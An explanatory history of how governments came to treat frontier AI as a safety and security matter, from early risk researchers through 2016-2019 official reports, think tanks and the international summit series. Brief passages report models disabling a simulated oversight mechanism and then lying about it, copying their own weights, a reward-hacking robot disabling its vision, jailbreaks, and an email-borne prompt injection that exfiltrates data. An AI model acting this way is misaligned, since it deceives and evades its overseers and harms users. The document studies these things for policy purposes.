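# How governments came to treat frontier AI as a safety and security matter, and the international summits that followed

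## What frontier AI and AI safety mean, and who worried about them before governments did

Since November 2023 governments have met at a series of international summits on artificial intelligence (AI). The first took place at Bletchley Park in England, and the next is due in Geneva in June 2027. The series began with a fairly narrow subject, the harm that the most capable AI systems might do by helping people build weapons, failing in dangerous ways, or escaping human control. A small number of philosophers, physicists and computer scientists had warned of such harm for years, starting well before any such system existed, and for most of that time governments left the subject to them. At Bletchley Park 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed to a joint declaration on these risks.

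### The terms

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of task, such as writing text, producing computer code and answering exam questions, while a narrow model does something specific, such as playing Go or predicting the shape of proteins. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) contains the first definition agreed between states. It covers highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the capabilities of "today's most advanced models", and any narrow AI with similarly harmful capabilities. The UK government's discussion paper for the summit, *Frontier AI*, had used nearly the same words but left out narrow systems. Its examples were the language models behind the chatbots ChatGPT, Claude and Bard.

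Both versions compare a model with the best of "today", so a model that was at the frontier in 2023 may no longer be. Neither sets a numerical threshold, which is convenient in a declaration but would be awkward in a statute. Critics at the time of the summit objected to the term "frontier AI" itself.

AI safety is work to prevent serious harm from AI systems, whether through misuse, accident or loss of human control. It includes checking before release whether a model would help someone make a nerve agent, and studying why a trained system sometimes pursues a goal that its developers did not intend. There is no settled boundary between AI safety and neighbouring concerns such as bias, privacy and copyright. The first edition of the scientific report that governments commissioned at Bletchley Park covered all of these. The second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare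 and colleagues, 2026), omits them and covers only risks that arise at the frontier.

Catastrophic risk is the risk of harm on the scale of a pandemic or a large war. The standard example is an AI system helping someone make a biological weapon. Much of the relevant science is already public, but a would-be attacker with little training lacks the practical knowledge of why an experiment went wrong and what to try next. An AI system can supply some of that knowledge. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which o3, an OpenAI model, outperformed 94% of the experts tested at troubleshooting virology protocols. In 2025 several developers released models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out, from their own tests, that the models would meaningfully help a novice. There is less evidence about how much AI helps with the remaining steps, which include obtaining equipment and controlled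 materials and carrying out difficult procedures by hand. A realistic experiment might break national law or the treaty on biological weapons, so researchers test harmless stand-ins.

Another example is a large cyberattack, such as one on a power grid, for which there is more direct evidence. In a competition run by DARPA, the research agency of the US defence department, one AI system found 77% of the weaknesses the organisers had planted in real software. In November 2025 an AI developer reported that an attacker had used its models to automate 80–90% of the effort of an intrusion, with people stepping in at the critical decisions. Defenders can use the same skill to find and repair weaknesses first, and Bengio and colleagues leave open whether attackers or defenders gain more.

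Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects. A pandemic that killed a hundred million people would be a catastrophe but not an existential one, because the survivors could rebuild. AI could pose an existential risk if a system escaped human control, so that nobody controlled it and regaining control was impossible or ruinously expensive. According to Bengio and colleagues, this would require three conditions at once. The system would need the ability to hide what it does, carry out long plans and resist shutdown. It would also need a tendency to use these abilities against the intentions of the people in charge. Finally, someone would have to deploy it where it could do damage, for example with access to cloud computing or financial systems.

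Laboratory experiments have produced some elements of a loss of control. When researchers told models to achieve a goal "at all costs", some disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about having done so. In at least one study, a model copied to new servers what researchers had presented as its own code and weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). These settings were staged, and on evidence published before December 2025, Bengio and colleagues judged that the systems of that time lacked the abilities needed for a real loss of control. Researchers disagree sharply about what comes next. Some think extinction is plausible, while others expect that AI systems will never acquire the necessary abilities, or that monitoring would catch dangerous behaviour early. In October 2023 the UK government described the risk as hypothetical and hotly disputed. The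 declaration that governments agreed at Bletchley Park refers to "serious, even catastrophic, harm" but does not use the words "existential" or "extinction".

### Why more computation gave better models, and why the results were hard to foresee

Developers do not write a language model's abilities into it line by line. They train it: the model predicts the next word in an enormous body of text, and after each error an algorithm slightly adjusts its weights. The unit for counting this work is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, which is a single piece of arithmetic such as an addition or a multiplication. With more computation a developer can train a larger model on more text, and the prediction error then falls in a strikingly regular way that researchers call a scaling law. In its simplest form,

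L = E + a / C^b

where L is the error, C the training computation, E a floor that no amount of training removes, and a and b constants that researchers estimate from smaller training runs. Every tenfold increase in C shrinks the part of the error above the floor by the same fraction. To predict the next word of a physics solution or a computer program well, a model needs something that works like knowledge of physics or programming, and so a lower error has tended to go with better exam results and better code. Bengio and colleagues report that the pattern has held across six orders of magnitude of model size, though it is an observed regularity and could fail at scales nobody has tried. Companies spent accordingly. By the UK government's count in 2023, the computation used in training had grown 55-million-fold in a decade. More recently developers have also gained a good deal by letting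 models compute for longer when they answer a question.

The law forecasts only average prediction error, so a developer can estimate the next model's error quite closely and still not know whether that model will be able to plan a chemical synthesis or break into a server. Some abilities seemed to arrive abruptly. For example, models became much better at adding large numbers once users prompted them to work step by step. Researchers dispute how sudden such jumps are, because a test that gives marks only for a fully correct answer can hide gradual improvement. Even if the improvement was gradual, nobody could reliably predict the full range of a model's abilities before training it.

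Inspecting the finished model did not help much either. It consists of hundreds of billions of numbers that do not correspond neatly to human concepts, so developers had to find out what it could do by trying it. They missed some abilities, which users often discovered after release. Better prompts, or software that lets a model use a web browser, could also add new abilities at a small fraction of the cost of training. Even when test results were reassuring, a model might therefore be able to do more than testers had managed to get it to do. Government officials can count computation before a model exists, but they can only test for dangerous abilities afterwards, and imperfectly.

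### The community that held the worry before 2016

Concern about losing control of machines is about as old as the computer. Bengio and colleagues trace it to Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener, all founding figures in computing. Wiener warned in 1960 that if people could not interrupt a machine in time, they had better be sure its purpose was the one they wanted. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing at Bletchley Park during the war, argued in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would set off an "intelligence explosion" and leave human intelligence far behind.

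For decades eminent people mentioned this only in passing. In the 2000s some people began to work on it professionally. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, founded in 2000 under another name, worked on little else. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who had set out the concept of existential risk in a 2002 paper, founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005 to study humanity's long-term prospects, with AI as one subject among several. At Cambridge, the philosopher Huw Price, the astronomer Martin Rees and Jaan Tallinn, an engineer who had helped to build Skype, started the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in 2012. That same year AlexNet, an image-recognition system from Geoffrey Hinton's group in Toronto, beat its rivals by a wide margin and convinced researchers that large neural networks worked. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman,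 2025) dates concern in Britain about catastrophic risks from AI to around the same time, and connects it with the progress of companies like DeepMind in London.

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) gave the community its fullest argument. Bostrom argued that a machine that surpassed people at most intellectual work would probably also surpass them at improving machines, so the step from human level to far beyond it might be short. Such a machine would not necessarily have good aims, because high intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any goal. Almost any goal would also give the machine reasons to stay switched on, keep its goal unchanged and gather resources. A machine with a carelessly specified goal could therefore come into conflict with humanity without any malice, and people might not get a second chance to specify the goal correctly. Bostrom concluded that the problem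 of control had to be solved before the machine was built.

The argument's weak point was that no AI system in 2014 came near the abilities it described. It also relied heavily on the speed of the first step, which nobody could measure. In 2015, Andrew Ng, then chief scientist of the Chinese company Baidu, compared the worry to a fear of overpopulation on Mars. His objection was mostly about timing and did not address the point about goals.

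Famous people took the argument to a wider public. The physicist Stephen Hawking told the BBC in December 2014 that "full artificial intelligence could spell the end of the human race", and Bill Gates said soon afterwards that he did not understand why more people were not concerned. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, which Tallinn and the physicist Max Tegmark had founded with others the year before, published an open letter on research priorities for AI. Hawking signed it, as did the entrepreneur Elon Musk, the founders of DeepMind and many prominent academic AI researchers. The letter emphasised the benefits of AI and called for research into making systems robust and beneficial, but did not call for a halt or slowdown. Its mildness probably made it useful, because computer scientists could sign it without endorsing a forecast of extinction. Musk then gave $10 million for research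 grants.

Some of the people who worried about AI were also building it. Shane Legg, who founded DeepMind in 2010 with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman, said in a 2011 interview that AI was his number one risk for the century, just ahead of an engineered pathogen. When Google bought the company in 2014, the founders reportedly asked for an ethics board as part of the deal. Sam Altman wrote in early 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. That December he and Musk, with several others, founded OpenAI as a non-profit that would build such intelligence to "benefit humanity as a whole", as quoted by Ritchie and colleagues. They reasoned that somebody would build it anyway, so careful people should get there early. An obvious objection is that each new developer, however careful, adds to the competition.

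The circle was small, and the same people appear repeatedly. Tallinn helped found two of the institutes and invested in DeepMind. Musk invested in DeepMind, paid for the Future of Life Institute's grants and co-founded OpenAI. The list of distinguished names in 2015 is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, because many of them had read the same book and attended the same meetings. These ties also meant that, when governments eventually sought advice, the researchers studying the danger and the executives running the leading companies already knew one another.

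### What a summit can produce

None of the usual products of these summits is legally binding. The most visible is a declaration, in which states record what they agree on. In the Bletchley Declaration, the governments "affirm", "resolve" and "encourage", and the text has no clause on ratification, enforcement or breach. The host may also issue a summary in its own name, as the UK government did with its *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023).

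Commitments are public promises that companies make about their own conduct, such as to publish a safety policy or let a government test a model before release. Governments sometimes join them. In a statement that the UK government (2023) published on the second day of the Bletchley Park summit, ten countries, the European Union and firms including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI backed collaboration on testing new models. A company that breaks such a promise risks little more than embarrassment unless a legislature writes the same duty into law. Bengio and colleagues note that a few jurisdictions have begun to make some of the industry's risk-management practices legal requirements.

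A summit can also commission a report, as the one at Bletchley Park did with the *International AI Safety Report*. Its writers have full discretion over the content but make no policy recommendations, so no government has to accept or reject anything in it. A government can also use a summit to launch a new body, as Britain did in November 2023 with its AI Safety Institute, a state organisation that tests advanced models and studies their risks. Such an institute has only the powers its own government gives it. Still, a report with a mandate for further editions and an institute with paid staff can continue after attention to a summit's declaration has faded.

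The table lists the summits held so far and the one in preparation. The New Delhi dates are the scheduled ones. They come from Fattahi's *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a commentary published shortly before the meeting that shares its title with the report. Swiss officials confirmed the Geneva summit's name to ThePrint, and its dates come from the Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026).

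| Date | Place | Host | Official name |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 November 2023 | Bletchley Park, England | United Kingdom | AI Safety Summit |
| 21–22 May 2024 | Seoul | South Korea, with the United Kingdom | AI Seoul Summit |
| 10–11 February 2025 | Paris | France, with India as co-chair | AI Action Summit |
| 16–20 February 2026 | New Delhi | India | India AI Impact Summit |
| 21–22 June 2027 | Geneva | Switzerland | Geneva AI Summit |

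## Early official reports, 2016 to 2019

On 12 October 2016 the White House and a committee of the British House of Commons each published a report on AI. Researchers who worried about machines escaping human control had sent evidence to both. The officials and the MPs discussed that worry briefly and advised their governments to concentrate on more immediate problems.

### The White House report

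The National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates science policy across the US federal government, gave the job to a subcommittee of officials from more than a dozen departments and agencies, including the Central Intelligence Agency and the National Security Agency. The White House science office held five public workshops, one of them on safety and control, and received 161 responses to a request for comments.

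In *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), the National Science and Technology Council distinguished narrow AI from general AI, a hypothetical system at least as capable as a person across the full range of cognitive tasks. It saw a "broad chasm" between the two. Researchers had made little headway in decades of trying to reach general AI by extending narrow systems. The Council agreed with experts in industry that general AI was at least decades away. According to the covering letter, machines were very unlikely to match human intelligence broadly within 20 years.

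The officials described the intelligence explosion accurately enough, including that it might end in human extinction, and added in a footnote that such growth was far from certain. They concluded that long-term concerns about superintelligent AI "should have little impact on current policy".

Besides the forecast, the Council gave another reason for this conclusion. It argued that in the near to medium term the government should adopt almost exactly the same policies whether or not the fears were justified. It said the best preparation for speculative risks was to deal with the security, privacy and safety problems of existing systems, and to pay for some longer-term research. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a June 2016 paper that the Council quoted at length, shows why this was plausible. In its running example, a cleaning robot whose designers reward it whenever it sees no mess may learn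 to disable its own vision. That is a nuisance in a cleaning robot, but the designers' mistake is of the same kind as the carelessly specified goal that Bostrom feared in a superintelligent machine, and an engineer could start work on it at once. Dario Amodei, the paper's first author and later a co-founder of Anthropic, spoke at the workshop on safety and control.

The argument works as long as research and ordinary safety engineering are the only available measures. It works less well for measures that make sense only if the fears are justified, such as requiring companies to report very large training runs. In 2016, though, it would have been hard to say which systems such a rule should cover.

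The Council wanted someone to keep watch on AI, but it doubted that forecasts would help much. One review had found that technology forecasts looking more than ten years ahead were rarely better than coin flips. Another had examined 95 predictions about AI made between 1950 and 2012, most of which put general AI about 20 years away. In *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) said that the second review was its own work, which means the Council's doubts about forecasts rested partly on research by some of the people most worried about AI.

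The officials looked for milestones that might show general AI was approaching, rather than for dates. Researchers at the workshops suggested several, such as a robot as good as a person at the full range of routine housework, or a single method that could do what had previously required many. They most often mentioned transfer learning, in which a system applies what it learned in one task to others. For example, a model trained to translate English into Spanish might quickly learn to translate Chinese into French, or to write poetry in Russian. The Council, advising an administration with three months left in office, recommended that its subcommittee monitor such milestones and report to senior officials, and that companies warn the government when one was near. It also foresaw that competition might make commercial laboratories more secretive and so harder to monitor.

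President Obama said much the same in an interview with *Wired*. He said general AI was still "a reasonably long way away" and that he had told his national security team to worry more about near-term threats, though he saw some prudence in thinking about benchmarks that would show it was coming.

Hibbard (2016), in *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI*, objected to the report's comparison of the promise of AI to the effect of mobile computing. He thought a better comparison was the appearance of life on Earth and the evolution of the human brain. He suspected that the officials knew this and had chosen a tamer comparison to avoid alarming the public. He may have been right about the scale of AI's impact, but the report also discusses extinction, which makes his suspicion harder to believe.

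### The House of Commons report

The British House of Commons Science and Technology Committee began its inquiry after the government failed to produce a short statement of the evidence behind its AI policy. *Robotics and artificial intelligence* (2016) drew on 67 written submissions, 12 witnesses and a visit to DeepMind, whose program AlphaGo had beaten the Go champion Lee Sedol that March.

The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2016), the record of its 24 May hearing, lists a joint submission from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and two allied organisations. Owen Cotton-Barratt of the Future of Humanity Institute appeared in person. In their report, the MPs cited him on the difficulty of explaining how AlphaGo had won, the privacy of medical data and Britain's strength in studying AI's implications.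 They also quoted a warning by Stephen Hawking and others that dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction would be "potentially our worst mistake ever". They turned to the definition of a robot in the next paragraph and did not return to Hawking's point in their conclusions.

Those conclusions list verification, transparency, bias, accountability, privacy and safety as the issues needing attention. The committee used "verification" to mean checking that a system works as its designers intended, which is difficult when the system keeps learning after release. It noted that DeepMind and Oxford academics were working on a way for people to interrupt a system repeatedly without the system learning to avoid the interruptions. The MPs treated this small, tractable part of the control problem as ordinary engineering.

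The committee thought it was too soon to regulate the whole sector. The trade association techUK had warned that rules at this stage might stifle innovation, and a robotics witness had asked for more testing before any further regulation. Tania Mathias, the acting chair, told the press that AI had "some way to go" before it resembled *Star Wars*, but that scrutiny should start immediately, according to Business Insider's *The UK is totally unprepared for our robot future, MPs warn*.

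For that purpose the MPs proposed a standing Commission on Artificial Intelligence at the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science. The innovation foundation Nesta had asked for something similar, as had the existential-risk institutes, which wanted it modelled on Mary Warnock's 1980s inquiry into the ethics of IVF. The commission's remit would have included advice on any regulation needed to limit the progress of AI, which was about as close as the committee came to addressing concerns about long-term risk.

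The government replied in January 2017, according to UK Parliament's *Robotics and artificial intelligence inquiry*, but the commission was never created. Ministers were more interested in growth. According to Seger (2024) in *UK AI Strategy Beyond 2024*, their 2017 Industrial Strategy made AI and data the first of four "Grand Challenges" and promised that Britain would lead in safe and ethical AI. In 2018 they set up a Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation to work on the responsible use of AI by companies and public bodies. A Commons committee returned to the governance of AI in August 2023 and listed twelve challenges, with bias first and an "existential challenge" last.

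### The Lords report and its proposed summit

In 2017 the House of Lords appointed a select committee on AI under Lord Clement-Jones. According to Verdict, a technology news site, the committee took evidence from more than 200 witnesses over ten months. It published its report, *AI in the UK: ready, willing and able?*, in April 2018.

The peers discussed superintelligent machines and the prospect of a world without work. They decided that many of the hopes and fears about AI were "out of kilter with reality" and that the real opportunities and risks were "of a far more mundane, yet still pressing, nature" (quoted by Ritchie and colleagues).

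They had several reasons. The systems in use were narrow, and many witnesses complained that public fears came from Hollywood and sensational newspaper stories. There was also plenty to do about algorithms that discriminated, companies that held vast amounts of personal data, and the dominance of a few large technology firms. The committee proposed a voluntary code under which companies would tell people when AI was making "significant or sensitive decisions" about them. Verdict's report that the peers wanted AI regulated "before it gets out of hand" was misleading. Bird & Bird's *Artificial Intelligence in the UK*, a summary for the law firm's clients, correctly noted that the peers saw no need for an AI regulator.

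One passage does touch on extreme harm. The last of the committee's five suggested principles for an AI code was that nobody should give AI the autonomous power to "hurt, destroy or deceive human beings". This rule limits what people may delegate to machines. It would cover an autonomous weapon, but not a system that acquires such a power without anyone deciding to grant it.

The committee proposed a summit because it judged that Britain could not match American or Chinese investment but could still hope to lead on ethics. It had also heard that China and India were ahead in computer-science education. In UK Parliament's press notice for the report, *UK can lead the way on ethical AI, says Lords committee*, Clement-Jones spoke of a "unique opportunity to shape AI positively for the public's benefit". The peers recommended that the government convene a global summit in London by the end of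 2019, where governments, companies, academics and civil society would agree on a common framework for the ethical development and use of AI. The summit would have covered all kinds of AI, with no special attention to the most capable systems.

The government published a formal reply but did not hold the summit. Ritchie and colleagues remark only that the date "proved optimistic". This was probably partly because Brexit occupied Theresa May's government until she left office in July 2019. By then the meeting was also less necessary, because another organisation had produced a common framework.

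### The OECD Principles, China's plan and Johnson's speech

That organisation was the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries that compares and coordinates economic policy. Its members and several other states adopted the OECD AI Principles in May 2019, which British experts had helped to draft. Under the Principles, AI should be inclusive, centred on people, fair, transparent, safe and accountable. The safety principle is that systems should function properly and pose no unreasonable safety risk in normal use, foreseeable misuse and other adverse conditions. A government could interpret "foreseeable misuse" to include help with a biological weapon, but the text does not mention catastrophe or extinction, and the Principles are not legally binding. They mattered mostly as a common vocabulary, and British officials were still drawing on them in 2023.

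China's cabinet, the State Council, had published its own plan in July 2017, with the goal of making the country the world's leading centre of AI innovation by 2030. Ritchie and colleagues attribute the plan partly to the impression AlphaGo's victories had made in China. The plan is mainly about industry and research, but in a passage on risk the State Council warned of effects on employment, privacy, social ethics and international relations. It told officials to watch jobs in the near term and ethics in the longer term, so that AI remains "safe and controllable". In Chinese policy that phrase can cover anything from faulty software to threats to political stability. The plan does not mention extinction. It alarmed Washington, where Congress soon created a National Security Commission on AI, concerned largely with competition with China.

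Boris Johnson, who had succeeded May as prime minister, came closer than any other head of government to naming the extreme risk in public, though he did so as a joke. In September 2019 he asked the UN General Assembly whether AI would mean helpful robots looking after the elderly or "pink-eyed terminators" sent from the future to wipe out humanity. Ritchie and colleagues take this as a return to the most extreme risks, which seems to overstate its importance, since Johnson spent much more of the speech on surveillance, personal data and authoritarian uses of technology. He also invited the delegates to a summit in London the following year to agree on principles for emerging technologies, a looser version of the Lords' idea. The pandemic then stopped most international gatherings. The government's next full statement on AI, its 2021 strategy, was again mostly about innovation and existing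 regulators, but a section near the end proposed some work on catastrophic risks.

### The case for bias, privacy and jobs

These documents concentrated on present harms, which was reasonable given what AI systems could do at the time.

AlphaGo could only play Go, and the Commons committee observed that translation programs struggled with syntax and did not understand the meaning of what they translated. The harms already occurring had identifiable victims, and a government could do something about them. Some American judges were using a commercial risk score in bail and sentencing decisions, and the news organisation ProPublica had published evidence that the scores were racially biased. A photo application had labelled pictures of black people as gorillas. DeepMind had obtained access to the records of patients in London hospitals, and it seemed unclear whether the patients had consented.

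Present harms were also harder technical problems than they looked. The National Science and Technology Council borrowed an example from the computer scientist Moritz Hardt, in which a website trains a model to detect false names. The model may learn that a first name which appears only once in the data is probably invented, a rule that works well for most of the population. But people from a small ethnic minority often have first names that are rare in the data, so the model rejects their real names more often. This can happen even if nobody intends it and the data represent the population perfectly. Safety problems can arise in the same way, when well-meaning developers build a system that does something they did not want and do not notice. The Council said that fairness and safety were technically related, which is the best support for its claim that work on present harms would build capacity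 to deal with later ones.

The argument about jobs depended less on evidence of current harm. A study of 17 countries had found that robots added about 0.4 percentage points to annual economic growth between 1993 and 2007. The president's economic advisers expected further automation to hurt low-paid workers most. In December 2016 the White House followed up with *Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy*, which called for "aggressive policy action" to help Americans whom automation left worse off, a stronger request than any the White House had made about superintelligence.

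The reports' weakness was how they divided up the subject. They treated catastrophe from AI as a distant risk, tied to machines that surpassed people at everything, and set it apart from present-day harms. They gave little thought to systems in between, which might fall well short of general human ability and still help somebody make a pathogen. Cyberattacks were a partial exception, since the Council expected even narrow AI to play a growing part in them. The forecast in the Council's covering letter runs until 2036, but governments had reason to worry about the most capable models well before anyone could tell whether it was correct.

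An early sign of such systems came in February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2. The company had trained it only to predict the next word of text from the web, but it could summarise articles, answer some questions and translate a little, mostly badly. This was a crude form of the transfer between tasks that researchers had told the White House to watch for. OpenAI held back the full version for nine months, citing the risk of misuse.

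## Research groups and think tanks that brought the concern to governments

Two weeks after OpenAI announced GPT-2, Georgetown University in Washington opened the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank, with $55 million from a single foundation, Open Philanthropy. CSET's stated subject was technology and national security, but Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* shows that the foundation filed the grant under "Potential Risks from Advanced AI". Two smaller British organisations, one in Oxford and one in London, were starting similar work at about the same time. Over the next few years, people from these groups advised governments on AI, and several took government jobs.

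### Three organisations and their donors

Most of the money came from effective altruists, whose movement began in Oxford around 2010. They try to work out how a given amount of money or time can do the most good. Many of them give to malaria prevention and other health programmes in poor countries. Some reason that far more people may live in the future than are alive now, so even slightly reducing the chance of human extinction would do a great deal of good, and they came to see AI as one of the likelier causes of extinction. The largest funder, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), mainly gives away the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna.

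CSET was by far the richest of the three organisations. Its first director, Jason Matheny, had run the research agency of the US intelligence services (Muehlhauser 2019, *Supporting a New Technology Security Policy Think Tank*). Luke Muehlhauser, who handled the grant for Open Philanthropy, had earlier been executive director of MIRI, which gave the new think tank a direct personal link to the people already worried about AI. A later increase of $42 million took CSET's funds to more than $100 million for 2019 to 2025, according to CSET, which by then had over 50 full-time staff and had produced more than 120 reports. Much of this work was about semiconductors, skilled migration and Chinese research, subjects that Congress already cared about. The Hewlett Foundation's *Georgetown University* describes a further $2 million grant, in November 2019, for a team on AI and cybersecurity.

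The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) worked on a much smaller budget. It began inside Oxford University as part of Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute and became independent in 2021. GovAI dates its work to 2016, while a wiki on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists, gives 2018 as the founding date. By July 2022 it had received nearly $3 million from Open Philanthropy, over $600,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes mostly Jaan Tallinn's money, and over $170,000 from Effective Altruism Funds. Open Philanthropy says one grant of about $2.5 million over two years was for research and a "talent pipeline" of people entering the field. GovAI trains researchers and publishes papers on how governments and companies might manage advanced AI. Its *Annual Report 2023 + Q1 2024*, by its director Ben Garfinkel and his colleagues, names Open Philanthropy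 as its largest funder and says GovAI will seek others.

Angus Mercer and Sophie Dannreuther started the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, originally called Alpenglow, in London in 2019. It works on extreme risks in general, including pandemics, and on how the British government plans for emergencies. Its donors have included the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Its best-known early publication, *Future Proof* (2021), written with the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, recommended that the government hire more people with technical knowledge of AI and keep AI out of the command of nuclear weapons. Jess Whittlestone, who led the centre's work on AI, later co-wrote one of the main papers on regulating frontier models.

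### AI misuse as a security problem

In February 2017, four months after the White House and Commons reports, researchers at Oxford held a workshop for specialists in AI safety, drones, cybersecurity, autonomous weapons and counterterrorism. A year later, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018) published the results in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*. Its 26 authors included staff of the Oxford and Cambridge institutes that had sent evidence to the Commons committee, three people from OpenAI, and experts from a defence think tank and a digital-rights group.

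They wrote about people who use AI to do harm on purpose. They set aside "AI safety", which they used only for unintended harm, a narrower meaning than governments later gave it. They also considered only technology that already existed or seemed plausible within five years. A reader could therefore accept everything they wrote while believing, as the White House did, that general AI was decades away.

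The central argument is that software could remove a trade-off attackers face between reaching many people and tailoring each message. In ordinary phishing, a criminal sends the same crude message to a million people and a few fall for it. In spear phishing, the criminal studies one victim's friends, employer and interests and writes a message to fit. This works far better but takes hours of skilled labour, so only valuable targets are worth the effort. If software can do the research and writing, the criminal can send a million tailored messages. More people can then carry out such attacks, including people who do not speak the victim's language, and they can target victims who were previously not worth the effort.

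Brundage and colleagues expected the same thing to happen in other fields. AI would make new attacks possible, such as imitating someone's voice or steering a swarm of drones too large for human pilots. Attacks would also be harder to trace, and people might be more willing to carry them out from a distance. They sorted the threats into digital, physical and political security, the last of which covered surveillance and propaganda. They illustrated the threats with short stories. In one, a cleaning robot of the same make as a ministry's robots follows them into the building, works beside them until it recognises the finance minister, and then explodes.

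This work addressed the risks that the 2016 reports had left out, between present harms and machines that surpass people at everything. Brundage and colleagues pointed out that AI could be central to many security problems "well before" it outperformed humans across the board, just as it was already useful in business without being able to do most jobs. The focus on security also brought the subject to other officials, in defence and interior ministries. These ministries routinely spend money preparing for attacks that have not happened yet, and they are used to acting on plausible threats without waiting for a forecast that everybody accepts.

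The recommendations were mild. Policymakers were to work closely with technical researchers, and researchers were to take the possible misuse of their work seriously, borrow good practice from computer security and involve more kinds of expert in the discussion. Ideas for further study included assessing risks before publication and monitoring "AI-relevant resources", an early hint of later proposals to track computing power. OpenAI's decision a year later to hold back the full GPT-2 was in the same spirit.

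The change of subject meant that the original worry, loss of control, dropped out almost entirely. So did the danger that competing developers would cut corners, which Brundage and colleagues called real and urgent but beyond their scope. Few attacks of this kind had occurred, so much of their evidence consisted of demonstrations and invented scenarios. They did not settle whether attackers or defenders would gain more in the long run. Their three domains did not include biology, which later became the standard example of catastrophic misuse.

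### The case for rules on the most capable models

Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues returned to the most capable models in *Frontier AI Regulation*, published in July 2023, eight months after the release of ChatGPT. The six people who led the work were from GovAI, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, the Brookings Institution and the University of Virginia. Another 18 people signed the paper, including Miles Brundage, by then at OpenAI, and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft.

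Anderljung and colleagues defined frontier AI as highly capable foundation models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. A foundation model is trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks. The word "could" matters because many of the proposed rules would apply before anybody knew what a model was able to do. Unlike the definition that governments agreed at Bletchley Park a few months later, this one leaves out narrow systems, such as a drug-discovery program that found over 40,000 candidate molecules when researchers used it to look for poisons. Anderljung and colleagues thought ordinary law could deal with such a program, because anyone who builds one knows what it is for.

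At the time, most proposals for regulating AI dealt with its use in particular settings, such as police work or power stations. Anderljung and colleagues gave three reasons why this would not be enough for frontier models.

One was that dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, even after release, because customers can train a model further on their own data. Years after GPT-3's release, a user found that the string of letters "solidgoldmagikarp" made it malfunction in a way nobody had recorded.

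Another reason was that developers cannot reliably control a model once it is in use. Users find prompts that get round the safeguards. An attacker can also hide instructions in an email that make the recipient's AI assistant send back private data. Even a filter that applied its rules perfectly would have trouble, because many requests are harmless or harmful depending on who makes them. A request for persuasive writing, for example, could be for a company's newsletter or a propaganda campaign.

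Finally, models spread beyond their developers. Training one of the most advanced models cost tens of millions of dollars in 2023, but running a finished one costs far less, so many more people can misuse a model than can build one. Meta gave researchers controlled access to its model LLaMA in February 2023, and within a week users had posted the weights on several websites. The following month, a Stanford group adapted LLaMA to imitate ChatGPT for less than $600, though the copy was not as good. Thieves might also take a model before its developer releases it.

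These problems make one another worse. A developer cannot design safeguards against an ability it has not noticed. If it publishes the model's weights before anyone notices the ability, it cannot take them back. Anderljung and colleagues concluded that regulation had to begin while a model was still in development.

They proposed that governments create a process for writing and updating safety standards, and that regulators be able to see what developers are doing through compulsory reports, audits and protection for whistleblowers. To make companies comply, governments could start with voluntary certificates and later set up a supervisory authority with the power to fine. The strictest option was a licence, which a company might need before releasing a frontier model, as a drug company needs approval to sell a medicine. It might even need a licence to develop the model, as American laboratories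 must register before they handle certain pathogens. The standards would require developers to test for dangerous capabilities, let outside experts examine the model, base the conditions of release on the assessed risk, and reassess that risk when new information came in.

The licence attracted the most criticism. Jeremy Howard, a developer of open-source AI software who had commented on a draft, argued that same month that such controls would concentrate a powerful technology in the hands of a few companies, and that governments should regulate harmful uses instead. His suspicion was easy to share because some of the paper's authors came from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, which could all afford a licence when smaller rivals might not. But Anderljung and colleagues also wrote that self-regulation would probably be insufficient, a conclusion that companies trying to avoid regulation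 would not welcome. They suggested subsidies for smaller firms, and thought licences for the systems of 2023 could be excessive. They conceded that their definition was too imprecise for a statute. As a first approximation, they suggested using models trained with more computation than any before, and mentioned an estimate of 10^26 FLOP.

### Routes into government

*Frontier AI Regulation* reached the US Senate the month it came out, when Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of neural networks who later chaired the *International AI Safety Report*, cited it in his testimony on 26 July 2023. Members of these groups also gave evidence themselves. On 1 November 2023, the day the Bletchley Park summit opened, GovAI's Anton Korinek submitted a statement to the Senate's AI Insight Forum about the effect of advanced AI on jobs. GovAI's advice therefore covered economic effects as well as catastrophic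 risks.

In Britain, GovAI worked more closely with officials. GovAI says that during 2023 it wrote memos for the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and lent it staff. It also published suggestions for what the summit should aim to achieve. Seconded researchers can draft documents and organise meetings, so they can take a more direct part in government work than witnesses before a committee.

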